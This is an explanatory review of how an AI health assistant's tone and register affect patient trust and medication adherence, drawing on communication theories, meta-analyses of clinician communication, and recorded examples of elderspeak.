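# How an AI assistant's tone and register affect patient trust and adherence

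## What tone, register, trust and adherence mean, and what theory predicts

Patients now get medical advice, medication reminders and answers to their questions from AI assistants, which are chatbots and messaging systems that generate text with large language models. Even when a message is medically correct, its wording may affect whether the patient believes it and acts on it. Tone is the attitude towards the patient that the wording conveys, such as respect, impatience or concern. Register is the variety of language a writer chooses for a situation, from formal and technical to casual. Researchers have studied both for much longer in doctors and nurses than in software. The main outcomes of interest are trust in whoever gives the advice and adherence, which is the extent to which patients do what their clinicians recommend.

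The five versions below word an instruction about a missed dose differently but keep the same medical content. The right rule for a missed dose depends on the medicine.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | You missed a tablet. Take it as soon as you remember. If the next one is nearly due, skip the missed one. Do not take two at once. |
| Condescending | Oh dear, did we forget our tablet, sweetheart? Let's take it as soon as we remember. If the next one is nearly due, we skip the one we missed. And we don't take two at once, do we? Clever girl! |
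| Blunt | You failed to take your tablet. Take it as soon as you remember. Next one nearly due? Then skip it. Do not take two at once. |
| Informal | Whoops, missed one? 😅 Pop it when you remember. If the next one's nearly due, skip it. Just don't double up lol |
| Falsely warm | I was so worried when I saw you had missed a tablet, because you mean a great deal to me. Please take it as soon as you remember. If the next one is nearly due, skip the missed one. Do not take two at once. I'm always here for you. |

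Condescension is wording that treats the patient as less capable than they are. The version above is close to elderspeak, speech to older adults that resembles baby talk, with pet names, "we" for "you" and exaggerated praise. In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 patients in a German hospital two video versions of the same scene, one in neutral language and one in elderspeak that included the line "Have we taken our tablets yet?" Forty patients preferred the neutral version, and several found the pet names and baby talk cold.

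Elderspeak also involves simplified sentences, so it is easy to confuse with plain language. A writer using plain language adjusts to the reader's knowledge of medicine, which is limited for most people of any age, while a condescending writer adjusts to an assumption about the reader's mental ability. *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums Affects Perceived Information Credibility* treats an expert's sparing use of jargon in a forum for lay people as fitting the audience, just as heavy jargon fits a forum for professionals. A rough test for condescension is whether a phrase can be deleted without making the instruction less clear, as "sweetheart" can.

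Directness means stating a finding or recommendation plainly, which is not a problem in itself. Bluntness is directness that ignores how the news or advice will affect the patient. The plain and blunt messages in the example are equally direct, and the blunt one differs mainly in the verb "failed", which presents a slip as a fault. Whether a message feels blunt can also depend on the reader. Even the plain version might feel blunt to someone frightened that the missed tablet has done harm, and the obvious fix, a sentence of reassurance, would add new medical content. Experiments on bluntness have to account for this, since the kinder version of a message often contains more information as well.

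Informality is casual wording, such as slang, jokes, emojis or first names. It fails only when it doesn't fit the occasion, which includes how well the speaker and the patient know each other. In interviews by Friedland and colleagues, one patient would accept "my dear" from a nurse they had known for a long time but not from one they had just met, and others objected to informal address from a stranger. An assistant messaging a patient for the first time is in the same position as a stranger.

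False warmth can mean an expression of care that the patient finds insincere, as in the example, where software says it was worried. It can also mean care that replaces accurate help, such as a reply that praises the patient for coping well but leaves out the warning about double doses. A patient would notice the insincerity but could be delighted with the incomplete reply, so satisfaction ratings can detect only the first kind.

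Researchers seldom vary these properties one at a time. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, built a "warm" chatbot whose answers opened with "Amazing question!" and contained emotional words and emojis, so it combined warmth with informality. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, compared a "friendly" chatbot with a "direct" one, but the friendly one also repeated its instructions when users seemed confused. An effect of "friendliness" in such a study is the combined effect of all the features that varied.

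### Trust and calibrated trust

According to Weber (2024), in *Measuring trust in one's physician*, most questionnaires on trust in doctors define trust as a patient's belief that the physician's words and actions are credible and that the physician will act in the patient's best interest. Weber found ten dimensions of trust across the main questionnaires, including technical competence, fidelity, honesty, confidentiality and fairness. For questions of tone, it is mostly enough to distinguish trust in competence (whether the source is knowledgeable) from trust in intentions (whether it is acting in the patient's interest). *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* divides trust into competence, integrity and benevolence, and the last two both concern intentions. *Relationship between self-care compliance, trust, and satisfaction among hypertensive patients in China*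 splits a standard ten-item scale into competence and benevolence.

Trust concerns the future and involves risk, which distinguishes it from satisfaction, the construct people most often confuse it with. *Assessment of Trust in Physician* describes trust as a patient's optimistic acceptance of a vulnerable situation. A patient can enjoy a kind message about a missed tablet and still ring the pharmacist before taking the tablet. These scales are harder to apply to software, because respondents who rate a chatbot's "intentions" may be thinking of the program, the hospital that sends the messages or the company behind the model, and each can deserve a different rating.

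More trust is not always better, since an assistant is sometimes wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the correctness of the advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, turn it into a number:

calibrated trust = P(follow | advice correct) − P(follow | advice wrong)

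A score of 1 means people follow all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice, and a score of 0 means correctness makes no difference to whether they follow it. Studies need to report both rates alongside the score, because the same score can hide different risks. People who follow all the correct advice and half the wrong advice score 0.5, and so do people who follow 60% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice, but the two groups face quite different dangers.

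Wadhwa and colleagues showed mock-up chats to 61 community health workers in rural India and asked whether they would follow the advice, half of which was wrong. One version was written in the voice of a fellow health worker telling stories about colleagues, and another in the formal voice of the health department. The workers liked the peer voice best (preferred in 53 of 61 comparisons) and the official voice least (11 of 61). On routine questions, they accepted 75% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones in the peer voice, compared with 90.5% of correct answers and 9.1% of wrong ones in the official voice. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they accepted every wrong answer in the peer voice and 7.1% of those in the official voice.

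The gap is large, and it is a reason not to use preference as a measure of good tone. However, it rests on few judgements, as 9.1% is consistent with a single acceptance among eleven wrong answers. The participants were trained workers giving a yes or no on a static picture, and many could compare the official-sounding answer with guidelines they had learned. The voices differed in name, picture and claimed source as well as tone, so a warm message that cites the same authority as a formal one might not cause the same harm.

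### Adherence and its measures

The World Health Organization defines adherence as how closely a patient's behaviour matches medical recommendations. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) reviews 314 studies and distinguishes three phases: starting a medicine, taking it as prescribed over time, and stopping. A message about a missed dose acts on the second phase, which some common measures capture better than others.

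Self-report, which 72% of the studies used, means asking patients about their adherence, usually with a questionnaire. It is cheap, but patients forget and tend to present themselves favorably. Many questionnaires also mix questions about doses with questions about attitudes and obstacles, so a score can't be converted into the number of tablets taken.

Pill counts compare the number of tablets left in the bottle with the number that should be left, but a missing tablet may have been thrown away. *Improving antiretroviral therapy adherence in resource‐limited settings at scale*, a paper on HIV treatment, uses the term "pill dumping" for patients discarding tablets before a count. Pharmacy refill records give the share of days for which a patient had medicine in hand, and researchers usually count 80% or more as adherent. These records cover large populations at low cost, but they don't show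 whether a patient who collected the medicine on time took it on a given day, so they could easily miss the whole effect of a reminder. Electronic monitors come closer to measuring doses taken because they log each opening of the container. However, a patient can open the bottle without taking a tablet, and people who know about the monitor may adhere better because of it.

Measured adherence can vary widely with the method used. In one study that Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao describe, adherence was 97.8% by refill records and 42.7% by electronic monitoring of the same patients. In another, 89.0% of patients were adherent by self-report and 34.4% by electronic monitoring. Self-report can also give the lower figure. A questionnaire with strict scoring gave 38–39%, compared with 70–71% by electronic monitoring.

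If an assistant both sends reminders and asks about missed doses, its tone may affect what patients report as well as whether they take their medication. Patients might admit more missed doses to a gentle assistant than to a scolding one, and the gentle one would then seem to produce worse adherence. Only a measure of adherence that does not depend on the conversation can rule this out.

### Correlation, odds ratio and standardised mean difference

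A correlation (r) expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment* compared how much people with diabetic foot ulcers said they wore a protective device with how much a sensor recorded. The correlation was 0.46, so people who reported more wear tended to wear it more. But the reports differed from the sensor by 43 percentage points on average and were mostly higher, which the correlation doesn't show because it ignores exaggeration that everyone shares. Trust and satisfaction mean different things, but they correlated at 0.73 among 352 Chinese outpatients in a study that Weber lists. In the same study, trust and adherence to treatment correlated at 0.44.

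An odds ratio compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On routine questions, the health workers in the Indian study followed 84.7% of correct answers (odds of 84.7 to 15.3, or about 5.5) and 58.7% of wrong ones (odds of about 1.4). Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of 3.90, while the ratio of the percentages is only 1.44. Wadhwa and colleagues write that the workers were nearly four times more likely to trust correct advice, which is true of the odds but badly overstates the difference in chances. This mistake is common when the outcome is frequent.

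The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. It lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, users gave the warm chatbot an average warmth rating of 5.66 (standard deviation 1.04) and the neutral chatbot 4.78 (1.24). Dividing the difference of 0.88 by the combined standard deviation of about 1.14 gives an SMD of 0.77. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating of the warm chatbot would be higher than roughly 78% of the ratings of the neutral one.

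### Why stated intention is a weak substitute

Many experiments on wording measure only whether people say they would follow the advice, and intention only partly predicts behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. The square of that correlation, about 17%, is the share of the variation in behaviour associated with intention. Reviews brought together in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) put that share between 18 and 23% across many behaviours. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 46% for the proportion of people who intended to exercise but did not.

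Finding out what happens when a message changes someone's intention takes experiments as well as correlations across people, and the experiments show an even weaker link between intention and behaviour. Conner and Norman report that a medium-to-large change in intention leads to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Some of this gap is a measurement artefact. Jekauc and colleagues point out that researchers often ask about a vague plan ("exercise regularly") and then measure something exact, such as minutes of exercise last week, which makes the link seem weaker than it is. Asking patients whether they intend to take tonight's tablet, then recording whether they take it, would reduce this problem.

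Vaccination messages show most clearly that a message's effect on intentions can differ from its effect on behaviour. Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, analysed a trial of text reminders among 93,354 patients of a Californian health system and tested the same texts on 3,181 people online. Wording that made the vaccine sound already theirs ("claim your dose") raised actual vaccination by about one percentage point more than a basic reminder, but had no detectable effect on the online participants' intentions. A link to an informational video raised intentions but not vaccinations. This may be partly because the online participants had to watch the video, while fewer than 21% of the patients chose to. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports a similar pattern for persuasive arguments, which raised intentions by 2.7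 percentage points and uptake by 1.3, too little to distinguish from zero. An experiment that compares tones by stated intention could therefore misidentify which one works best.

### Five theories of how wording works

Communication accommodation theory describes how people adjust their language to whomever they are talking to, partly to be understood and partly to manage social distance. *Interlocutors’ Age Impacts Teenagers’ Online Writing Style* summarises the main finding, which is that listeners generally like speakers to converge towards their way of talking but rarely want complete convergence, and too much can seem patronising or like parody. The theory therefore predicts problems both with a message full of drug names, which adjusts too little to a lay reader, and with baby talk, which adjusts too much. *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health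 Consultations* lists five channels of adjustment, including how intelligible speakers are, how much feeling they show and how they use power. A message may be right in one channel and wrong in another, so the blunt version of the missed-dose message is intelligible but may still be wrong in how much feeling it shows or how it uses power.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in chat logs, language models adapt to their users' style more than users adapt to the models'. A patient who writes in slang may therefore get slang back, even when the subject has turned serious and no designer chose that register.

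Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in the 1970s and 1980s, explains why an instruction needs softening at all. People want others to approve of them, and they want to act without interference; the theory calls these wants positive and negative face. An order threatens negative face and a criticism threatens positive face. The weight of the threat is a sum:

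W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two parties, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture considers the request or advice to be. The greater W is, the more the speaker should soften the wording, except in emergencies, when bare commands are acceptable. W is small for an instruction such as "Take it as soon as you remember" and large for advice to give up alcohol. The theory's standard softeners include pet names and an inclusive "we", which signal that speaker and listener belong together. Elderspeak, which uses both, is therefore polite in form, and a defender of the theory has to add that it insults patients who want to be seen as competent adults.

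Reactance, a concept the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the motive to win back a freedom that seems under threat. A patient told that they must take a tablet may be offended, as politeness theory predicts, but reactance theory predicts that they may also refuse it to assert their freedom, even if they had meant to take it. Commands, blame and words like "never" should make refusal more likely, and explicitly reminding patients that the choice is theirs should make it less likely. The Indian health workers are a partial counterexample, because they disliked the official voice and found it strict but still followed about nine in ten of its correct answers. They were accountable to the health department, which may have made refusal riskier for them than for a patient taking medicine alone.

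Psychologists who study first impressions find that people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. These resemble the two parts of trust, which concern intentions and ability. Derner and colleagues connect perceived warmth in AI systems with emotional trust and satisfaction, and perceived competence with trust in performance. This predicts that one phrase can raise one kind of trust while lowering the other. In their experiment, users had to find an embassy on a map. They were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot than with the direct one and succeeded more often with it, though its repeated instructions could explain the higher success rate. Participants who had only a list of written steps did best, so written steps may be worth considering for something as short as a missed-dose rule.

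The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violation theory, which holds that unexpected wording draws attention to the speaker. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on how the listener interprets the wording and what they think of the speaker. A joke may please a patient when it comes from a familiar nurse but alarm them when it comes from a hospital's results service. Patients' expectations of chatbots are also changing. The neutral chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* scored above the middle of the warmth scale, so its users already found ordinary chatbot prose fairly warm. A curt reply may therefore surprise patients more than a warm one.

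### Social actors or machines

All five theories come from research on people, and researchers dispute whether they apply to software. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people apply social rules to any technology with human-like cues, even when they know it is artificial. If they are right, studies of rude and kind clinicians are a fair guide to how patients will respond to rude and kind chatbots. The opposing view is that people judge a machine by their beliefs about machines. They may think machines are objective or unreliable, but either way they think machines can't care about them. On this view, patients would take little offence at a curt chatbot and wouldn't believe one that expressed affection.

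Yazan and colleagues found evidence for both views. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and tracked which websites they opened to check its answers. The decision to check depended mainly on what users already thought of chatbots; some checked everything, others nothing. That favours the machine view, although the researchers measured general trust in chatbots after the task, which might have changed it. But users of the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers, so tone also had an effect. People's beliefs about machines may determine whether they check, and social habit may influence whether they accept the answers they don't check.

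Evidence from how people use language with a model is also mixed. In the chat logs, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found that users adapt to a language model about as much as people adapt to one another, as the social view predicts. Derner and colleagues found only scattered signs of such adaptation in their short navigation task. Length and purpose may explain the difference, and a missed-dose reminder is more like the navigation task than like an open-ended chat.

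The views disagree most about false warmth, such as an assistant saying "I was so worried." A patient who responds to the assistant socially may take this as kindness, while one who responds to it as a machine will take it as a script. The predictions compare as follows.

| Theory | Condescension | Bluntness | Informality | False warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication accommodation | Offends, because it over-adjusts to a stereotype | Offends, because it under-adjusts to the patient's feelings | Pleases a patient who writes casually; resembles parody if overdone | Offends when the concern exceeds what the patient has shown |
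| Politeness | Softens in form, but denies the patient's standing as a competent adult | Offends more as distance and imposition grow; acceptable in an emergency | Softens advice between familiars; presumes too much from a stranger | Softens the instruction if the patient believes it |
| Reactance | Provokes refusal when it comes with control | Provokes refusal, most of all with blame or "must" | Reduces pressure, so refusal falls | Provokes refusal if the care feels like guilt |
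| Warmth and competence | Lowers trust in intentions, despite the affectionate words | Lowers perceived warmth; may leave trust in competence intact | Raises perceived warmth, lowers perceived competence | Raises trust in intentions if believed, lowers it if not |
| Expectancy violation | Offends most from a source with a professional image | Harms more where patients expect friendly chatbots | Depends on the source and the seriousness of the subject | Depends on whether the patient welcomes intimacy from software |
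| Beliefs about machines | Suggests a badly designed product more than an insult | Does little harm, because people excuse terseness in a machine | Suggests an unserious product | Fails, because software cannot care |
| Where they conflict | Pet names and "we" may signal closeness or contempt | The patient may refuse the advice, or dislike the tone and follow it anyway | Casual wording may signal closeness or incompetence | Professed care may win trust, including trust in wrong advice, or destroy it |

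## Meta-analyses of clinician communication and patient outcomes

Tone is one part of how clinicians communicate, along with explaining, listening and asking questions. If communication as a whole made little difference to whether patients follow advice, tone alone would be unlikely to make much. Most estimates of the overall difference come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Some of the studies are correlational, meaning that researchers measure how well clinicians already communicate and check whether the patients of better communicators adhere more. Others are trials, in which some clinicians receive training or follow a communication programme and researchers compare their patients with those of the other clinicians.

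### Zolnierek and DiMatteo's estimates

Zolnierek and DiMatteo (2009), in *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment*, searched the literature from 1949 to August 2008 and found 106 correlational studies and 21 experiments on training physicians to communicate. In the correlational studies, patients adhered better when their physicians communicated better, with a pooled correlation of 0.19, or about 4% of the variation in adherence. In the experiments, the odds that a patient adhered were 1.62 times as high when the physician had received training.

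These averages cover many illnesses and almost sixty years of medicine. They also mix several ways of measuring adherence, which Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao showed can give very different rates for the same patients. *The effect of physician-patient collaboration on patient adherence in non-psychiatric medicine* (2009), a narrower meta-analysis, pooled 48 studies of how far physicians and patients work together. It also found a positive association with adherence, with a small mean effect size of 0.145. The association held for children and adults, for chronic and acute conditions, and for primary physicians and specialists.

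### Turning the estimates into adherence rates

A simple conversion, the binomial effect size display, turns a correlation into two percentages by adding half of it to 50% and subtracting half of it from 50%:

adherence with good communication = 50% + 9.5% = 59.5%

adherence with poor communication = 50% − 9.5% = 40.5%

Non-adherence is 40.5% among patients of good communicators and 59.5% among patients of poor communicators. Zolnierek and DiMatteo describe this gap as a 19% higher risk, but it is a gap of 19 percentage points, and the risk is 47% higher in relative terms.

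The conversion assumes that half of all patients adhere and that half have a physician who communicates well. The first assumption is reasonable for long-term medicines. *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners’ communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 50% of patients don't take long-term treatment as prescribed. If 80% of patients adhered, the same correlation would give adherence rates of 87.6% for patients whose physicians communicate well and 72.4% for the rest, a gap of 15 points.

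Sorting physicians into good and poor communicators is harder to defend, since most are somewhere in the middle. If communication and adherence both follow bell curves and we divide each at its midpoint, the gap in adherence is (2/π) × arcsin(0.19), or about 12 points, with roughly 56% adherence among patients of the better communicators and 44% among patients of the poorer ones. The usual conversion therefore probably overstates the difference between an ordinary good communicator and an ordinary poor one. Neither calculation shows that communication caused the difference.

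In the training experiments, training physicians multiplied the odds of patient adherence by 1.62. If 50% of patients adhere when their physician has not had the training, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.62:1, which is an adherence rate of 61.8% (1.62 ÷ 2.62). That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, or one more adherent patient for every eight or nine whose physician has had the training.

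This calculation assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every base rate. Even then, the gain in percentage points shrinks as the base rate rises. Keshtkar and colleagues cite a review in which patients failed to fill about 15% of prescriptions for chronic conditions. If training had the same odds ratio for filling prescriptions, it would raise the rate from 85% to about 90%. The calculation also assumes that the 21 experiments are a fair sample of what training achieves. If researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results, the true gain is smaller.

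### Newer evidence on adherence

Keshtkar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies published from 2014 to January 2025, with 8,671 patients and a wider range of clinicians, including nurses and pharmacists. Eight of the correlational studies could be pooled, and their combined correlation was 0.35, well above the older figure. The six randomised trials, with 733 patients in total, gave a standardised mean difference of 0.42. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a slight harm to a very large benefit.

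The trials' results also varied far more than chance would explain. Most of the variation comes from one Turkish trial, and little of the average effect would remain without it. In that trial, nurses used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out patients' own reasons for change, with 40 cancer patients. These patients scored 83.0 on an adherence questionnaire, compared with 68.1 for 40 others. The difference is an SMD of about 1.8, which is extremely large for a counselling programme. The four trials with pharmacists had a pooled SMD of just 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the remaining trial, of hospital physicians treating 44 cancer patients, adherence was slightly lower in the group with the communication programme.

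How the researchers measured adherence may explain part of this. The patients in the Turkish trial reported their own adherence, and people who have just had several friendly conversations with a nurse about their medicines may not want to admit to missed doses. Of the 24 studies in the review, 18 relied on self-report alone. The largest trial, with 377 French patients with diabetes, used pharmacy refill records. Adherence was 94.8% after an interview with a pharmacist and 92.3% without one. Reluctance to admit missed doses can't affect refill records, but with adherence already above 90%, there was little room for improvement.

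Trials of better communication at hospital discharge look more encouraging. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* pooled 15 trials with 4,033 patients and found that patients who received a communication programme were 1.24 times as likely to be adherent 30 days later. If 50% of patients were adherent without a programme, 62% would be adherent with one, almost exactly the figure from Zolnierek and DiMatteo's odds ratio.

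The match is less reassuring than it looks because nine of the 15 trials had a high risk of bias, and a statistical test suggested that small trials with disappointing results were missing from the literature. The benefit was also concentrated in trials whose patients averaged over 65, where the ratio was 1.58. In trials with younger patients, it was 1.05, which is compatible with no effect. Older patients often leave hospital with more medicines to keep track of, so clear instructions might explain this benefit as easily as a kind manner.

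### Trials with health outcomes

Adherence matters mainly because it affects health, so researchers can also judge communication by whether it makes patients healthier. In *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) pooled health outcomes, such as blood pressure, weight loss and pain, from 13 randomised trials that tried to change the relationship between clinicians and patients. They excluded trials that measured only adherence or satisfaction, and trials in which one group had longer appointments, since extra time might help patients whatever the clinician's manner.

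The average effect was small but statistically significant, with an SMD of 0.11. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average patient in the treatment groups did better than about 54% of patients in the control groups. Kelley and colleagues defend the importance of small effects by noting that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is an SMD of only 0.06. But heart attacks are rare, so even a drug that prevents a good share of them will have a small SMD, and each one it prevents matters a great deal. An SMD of 0.11 on a pain score means only that patients on average have very slightly less pain.

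Even this small effect may not be due to the relationship alone. In eight of the 13 trials, the treatment group also received something that might itself improve health, such as written materials, coaching before the appointment or monthly performance reports for their physicians.

*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) came closer to the question of tone by separating empathy from optimism. It covered 28 randomised trials with 6,017 patients. In the seven trials of empathic consultations, patients did slightly better on pain, anxiety and satisfaction (SMD 0.18). Three of those seven trials concerned chronic pain, and the others ranged from irritable bowel syndrome to distress in cancer patients, according to a later analysis, *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*. Most of the outcomes in the empathy trials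 were reported by patients themselves, and none was adherence.

In trials where clinicians gave positive messages, encouraging patients to expect a benefit, the effects on some outcomes were larger. The SMD was 0.43 for psychological outcomes (mostly pain) and 0.18 for physical outcomes such as lung function and length of hospital stay. "This should ease your pain within a few days" may sound warm, but it is also a prediction, so a clinician or an assistant can honestly say it only when it is likely to be true. The results therefore don't justify adding cheerful phrases to every message.

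Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) have since tested empathy and optimism together in a large trial, reported in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*. They evaluated EMPathicO, an online course that takes less than an hour and teaches clinicians to express empathy and realistic optimism. They randomised 53 general practices in England and Wales, with 233 practitioners, and followed 1,682 patients for six months. Patients didn't know that some practitioners had taken a course, and the researchers didn't tell practitioners which patients were taking part. This makes it less likely that either group changed their behaviour or answers to please the researchers.

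The course had no detectable effect on patients. Among the 806 who came about muscle or joint pain, the groups differed by 0.06 points on a pain scale from 0 to 10, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.31. Bishop and colleagues had taken one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients, so a worthwhile average benefit for pain is very unlikely. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how able patients felt to cope with their illness, whether they came about pain or something else.

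Practitioners who took the course felt more confident about conveying empathy and optimism, and still did 34 weeks later. But that doesn't show that they behaved differently, and the course may have changed too little of what they said. Empathy courses last ten hours on average, according to a review that Bishop and colleagues cite. Practitioners may also have spoken more warmly without this making any difference to pain. Even the effect in the seven earlier empathy trials would have been hard to notice. Their SMD of 0.18 is about 0.6 points out of 10, using the spread of pain scores that Bishop and colleagues assumed when planning their trial.

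Patient satisfaction seems easier to improve than health. HealthDay's *Practitioner Empathy Interventions Can Improve Patient Satisfaction* describes a review of 14 randomised trials with 1,986 patients, all of which suggested that empathy programmes made patients more satisfied. All 14 trials raised concerns about bias, and the reviewers could not estimate the size of the effect because of poor reporting. Still, if satisfaction rises so consistently while pain barely changes, a satisfaction survey is a poor guide to whether a new way of talking to patients improves their health.

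### Why correlations are larger than trial effects

The table puts the main results on the SMD scale. For correlations, the conversion is SMD = 2r/√(1 − r²), which again assumes two groups of equal size.

| Review | Evidence | Outcome | Approximate SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keshtkar and colleagues | 8 correlational studies | Adherence | 0.75 |
| Zolnierek and DiMatteo | 106 correlational studies | Adherence | 0.39 |
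| Keshtkar and colleagues | 6 trials | Adherence | 0.42, compatible with zero |
| Keshtkar and colleagues | The 4 pharmacist trials among these 6 | Adherence | 0.13, compatible with zero |
| Zolnierek and DiMatteo | 21 training experiments | Adherence | 0.25 |
| Howick and colleagues | 7 trials of empathy | Pain, anxiety and satisfaction | 0.18 |
| Kelley and colleagues | 13 trials | Health | 0.11 |

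In both reviews that used both methods, the correlational studies give the larger figure. One likely reason is that the same patient often rates the physician and reports their own adherence. A contented patient may score both highly, regardless of what the physician said or how many tablets they took. If general contentment correlates at 0.5 with each answer and nothing else connects them, the two answers will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is more than Zolnierek and DiMatteo's average, even though communication has no effect on adherence in this example.

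This can't be the whole explanation, because the link also appears in pharmacy records. Keshtkar and colleagues include a study of 2,571 American patients with high blood pressure, in which better communication was associated with higher odds of adherence, measured by refill data (odds ratio 1.38). Refill data avoid the bias of patients' flattering self-reports, but they don't control for other differences between patients who rate their physicians highly and those who don't.

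In Nautilus' *The Power of Physician Empathy*, the social psychologist Claire Ashton-James points out that patients' expectations, personality and pain all affect how they rate their doctors. Someone who is depressed or in severe pain may find the doctor cold and may also struggle to keep up with treatment. Adherence can also affect communication, since a physician may well be friendlier to a patient who follows advice than to one who ignores it. Randomisation deals with both problems because chance makes the groups similar at the start.

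Even if communication caused the whole correlation, trials of communication training would show smaller effects than correlational studies. Correlational studies compare physicians across the full range of communication skill, while a training course improves each physician by only part of that range. With a correlation of 0.19, a physician whose communication improved by half a standard deviation would raise adherence by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

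By that reasoning, the older training experiments worked suspiciously well. To produce an SMD of 0.25 through communication alone, training would have to improve physicians' communication by about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average physician past roughly nine in ten colleagues. Crude questionnaires may explain some of this, since errors in measuring communication lower its measured correlation with adherence. But training also changes many behaviours at once. Kelley and colleagues list asking open questions, not interrupting, responding to fears and checking that patients understand the treatment. Patients may adhere better after such training because they understand the dose for the first time, whatever they think of the physician's tone.

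### The missing evidence on tone

Kelley and colleagues divide what clinicians do into emotional care, such as warmth, respect and empathy, and cognitive care, such as explaining and gathering information. They set out to study emotional care but had to widen their review because most trials combined the two. The five trials without added materials don't separate them either. One taught physicians to share decisions with patients, which changes what they discuss as well as how the physician sounds. So none of the pooled figures shows the effect of tone when the medical content stays the same, as it does in the five missed-dose messages.

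Most of the trials also compare ordinary care with an attempt to improve on it. Condescension and bluntness are worse than ordinary care, and they could do much more harm than extra empathy does good. A patient may barely notice that a polite doctor has become a little warmer, yet leave for good after one insult. Only two of Kelley and colleagues' 13 trials deliberately made the control group's experience worse. In an acupuncture trial, practitioners in the control group tried to show less empathy and talk as little as possible. In a trial on giving up smoking, physicians in the control group acted in a controlling way and gave patients little say. Two trials with different treatments, outcomes and kinds of poor communication are too few to estimate the harm, and neither tested informality or false warmth.

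The evidence also comes almost entirely from spoken conversation. Keshtkar and colleagues excluded text messages, emails, electronic reminders and written instructions, and Bishop and colleagues excluded patients who consulted only in writing. In a consultation, a physician can soften a blunt sentence with a smile or a pause, and can see when a patient doesn't find a joke funny. A patient reading a message from an assistant has only the words. Poor wording might therefore do more harm in writing than in person. It might also do less, if patients don't expect software to be polite.

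## Recordings of clinicians talking down to patients and framing advice

Most of the pooled studies rely on ratings and questionnaires, whereas recordings preserve the clinician's words and, in some studies, what the patient did next. Researchers have recorded elderspeak, the baby-talk register used in the condescending missed-dose message, more often than any other form of condescension. Shaw and Gordon (2021), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles on it, beginning with two from American nursing homes in 1981. In one of those, 22% of the things staff said to residents contained baby talk, and three-quarters of that baby talk was indistinguishable from speech to two-year-olds. Staff usually mean well, and nursing assistants have told researchers that they talk this way to make residents comfortable, help them understand and get them to cooperate.

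### The 11 features of elderspeak

To count elderspeak in recordings, researchers can use the Iowa Coding Scheme for Elderspeak, which lists 11 features. The examples below come from *Elderspeak communication and pain severity as modifiable factors to rejection of care* (2022), for which Shaw, Ward and colleagues recorded nurses and nursing assistants looking after patients with dementia in an American hospital.

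| Feature | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diminutives | Uses a pet name | "I'll let go in just a second, dear." |
| Childish terms | Uses nursery words | "You might feel like you have to go poo-poo" |
| Collective pronouns | Says "we" for "you" | "Nope, we are gonna stay in bed though." |
| Short words and phrases | Clips speech into fragments | "Sit back. Sit down." |
| Directives | Gives an order | "Just lay there. Just relax, okay?" |
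| Reflectives | Asks for something as a favour to the speaker | "Would you take some medicine for me?" |
| Minimising words | Makes the task sound trivial | "I'm just gonna borrow one of your toes, okay?" |
| Exaggerated praise | Applauds something ordinary | "You're a pro." |
| Laughter | Laughs at the patient | "Are you gettin' cold, Frank?", with a chuckle |
| Tag questions | Adds a question that expects a yes | "Oh, it feels pretty good, doesn't it?" |
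| Exaggerated prosody | Speaks in a high, sing-song or over-articulated voice | Any words |

The list varies a little between papers. In the hospital study, Shaw and colleagues also counted interruptions, such as a nurse finishing a patient's word.

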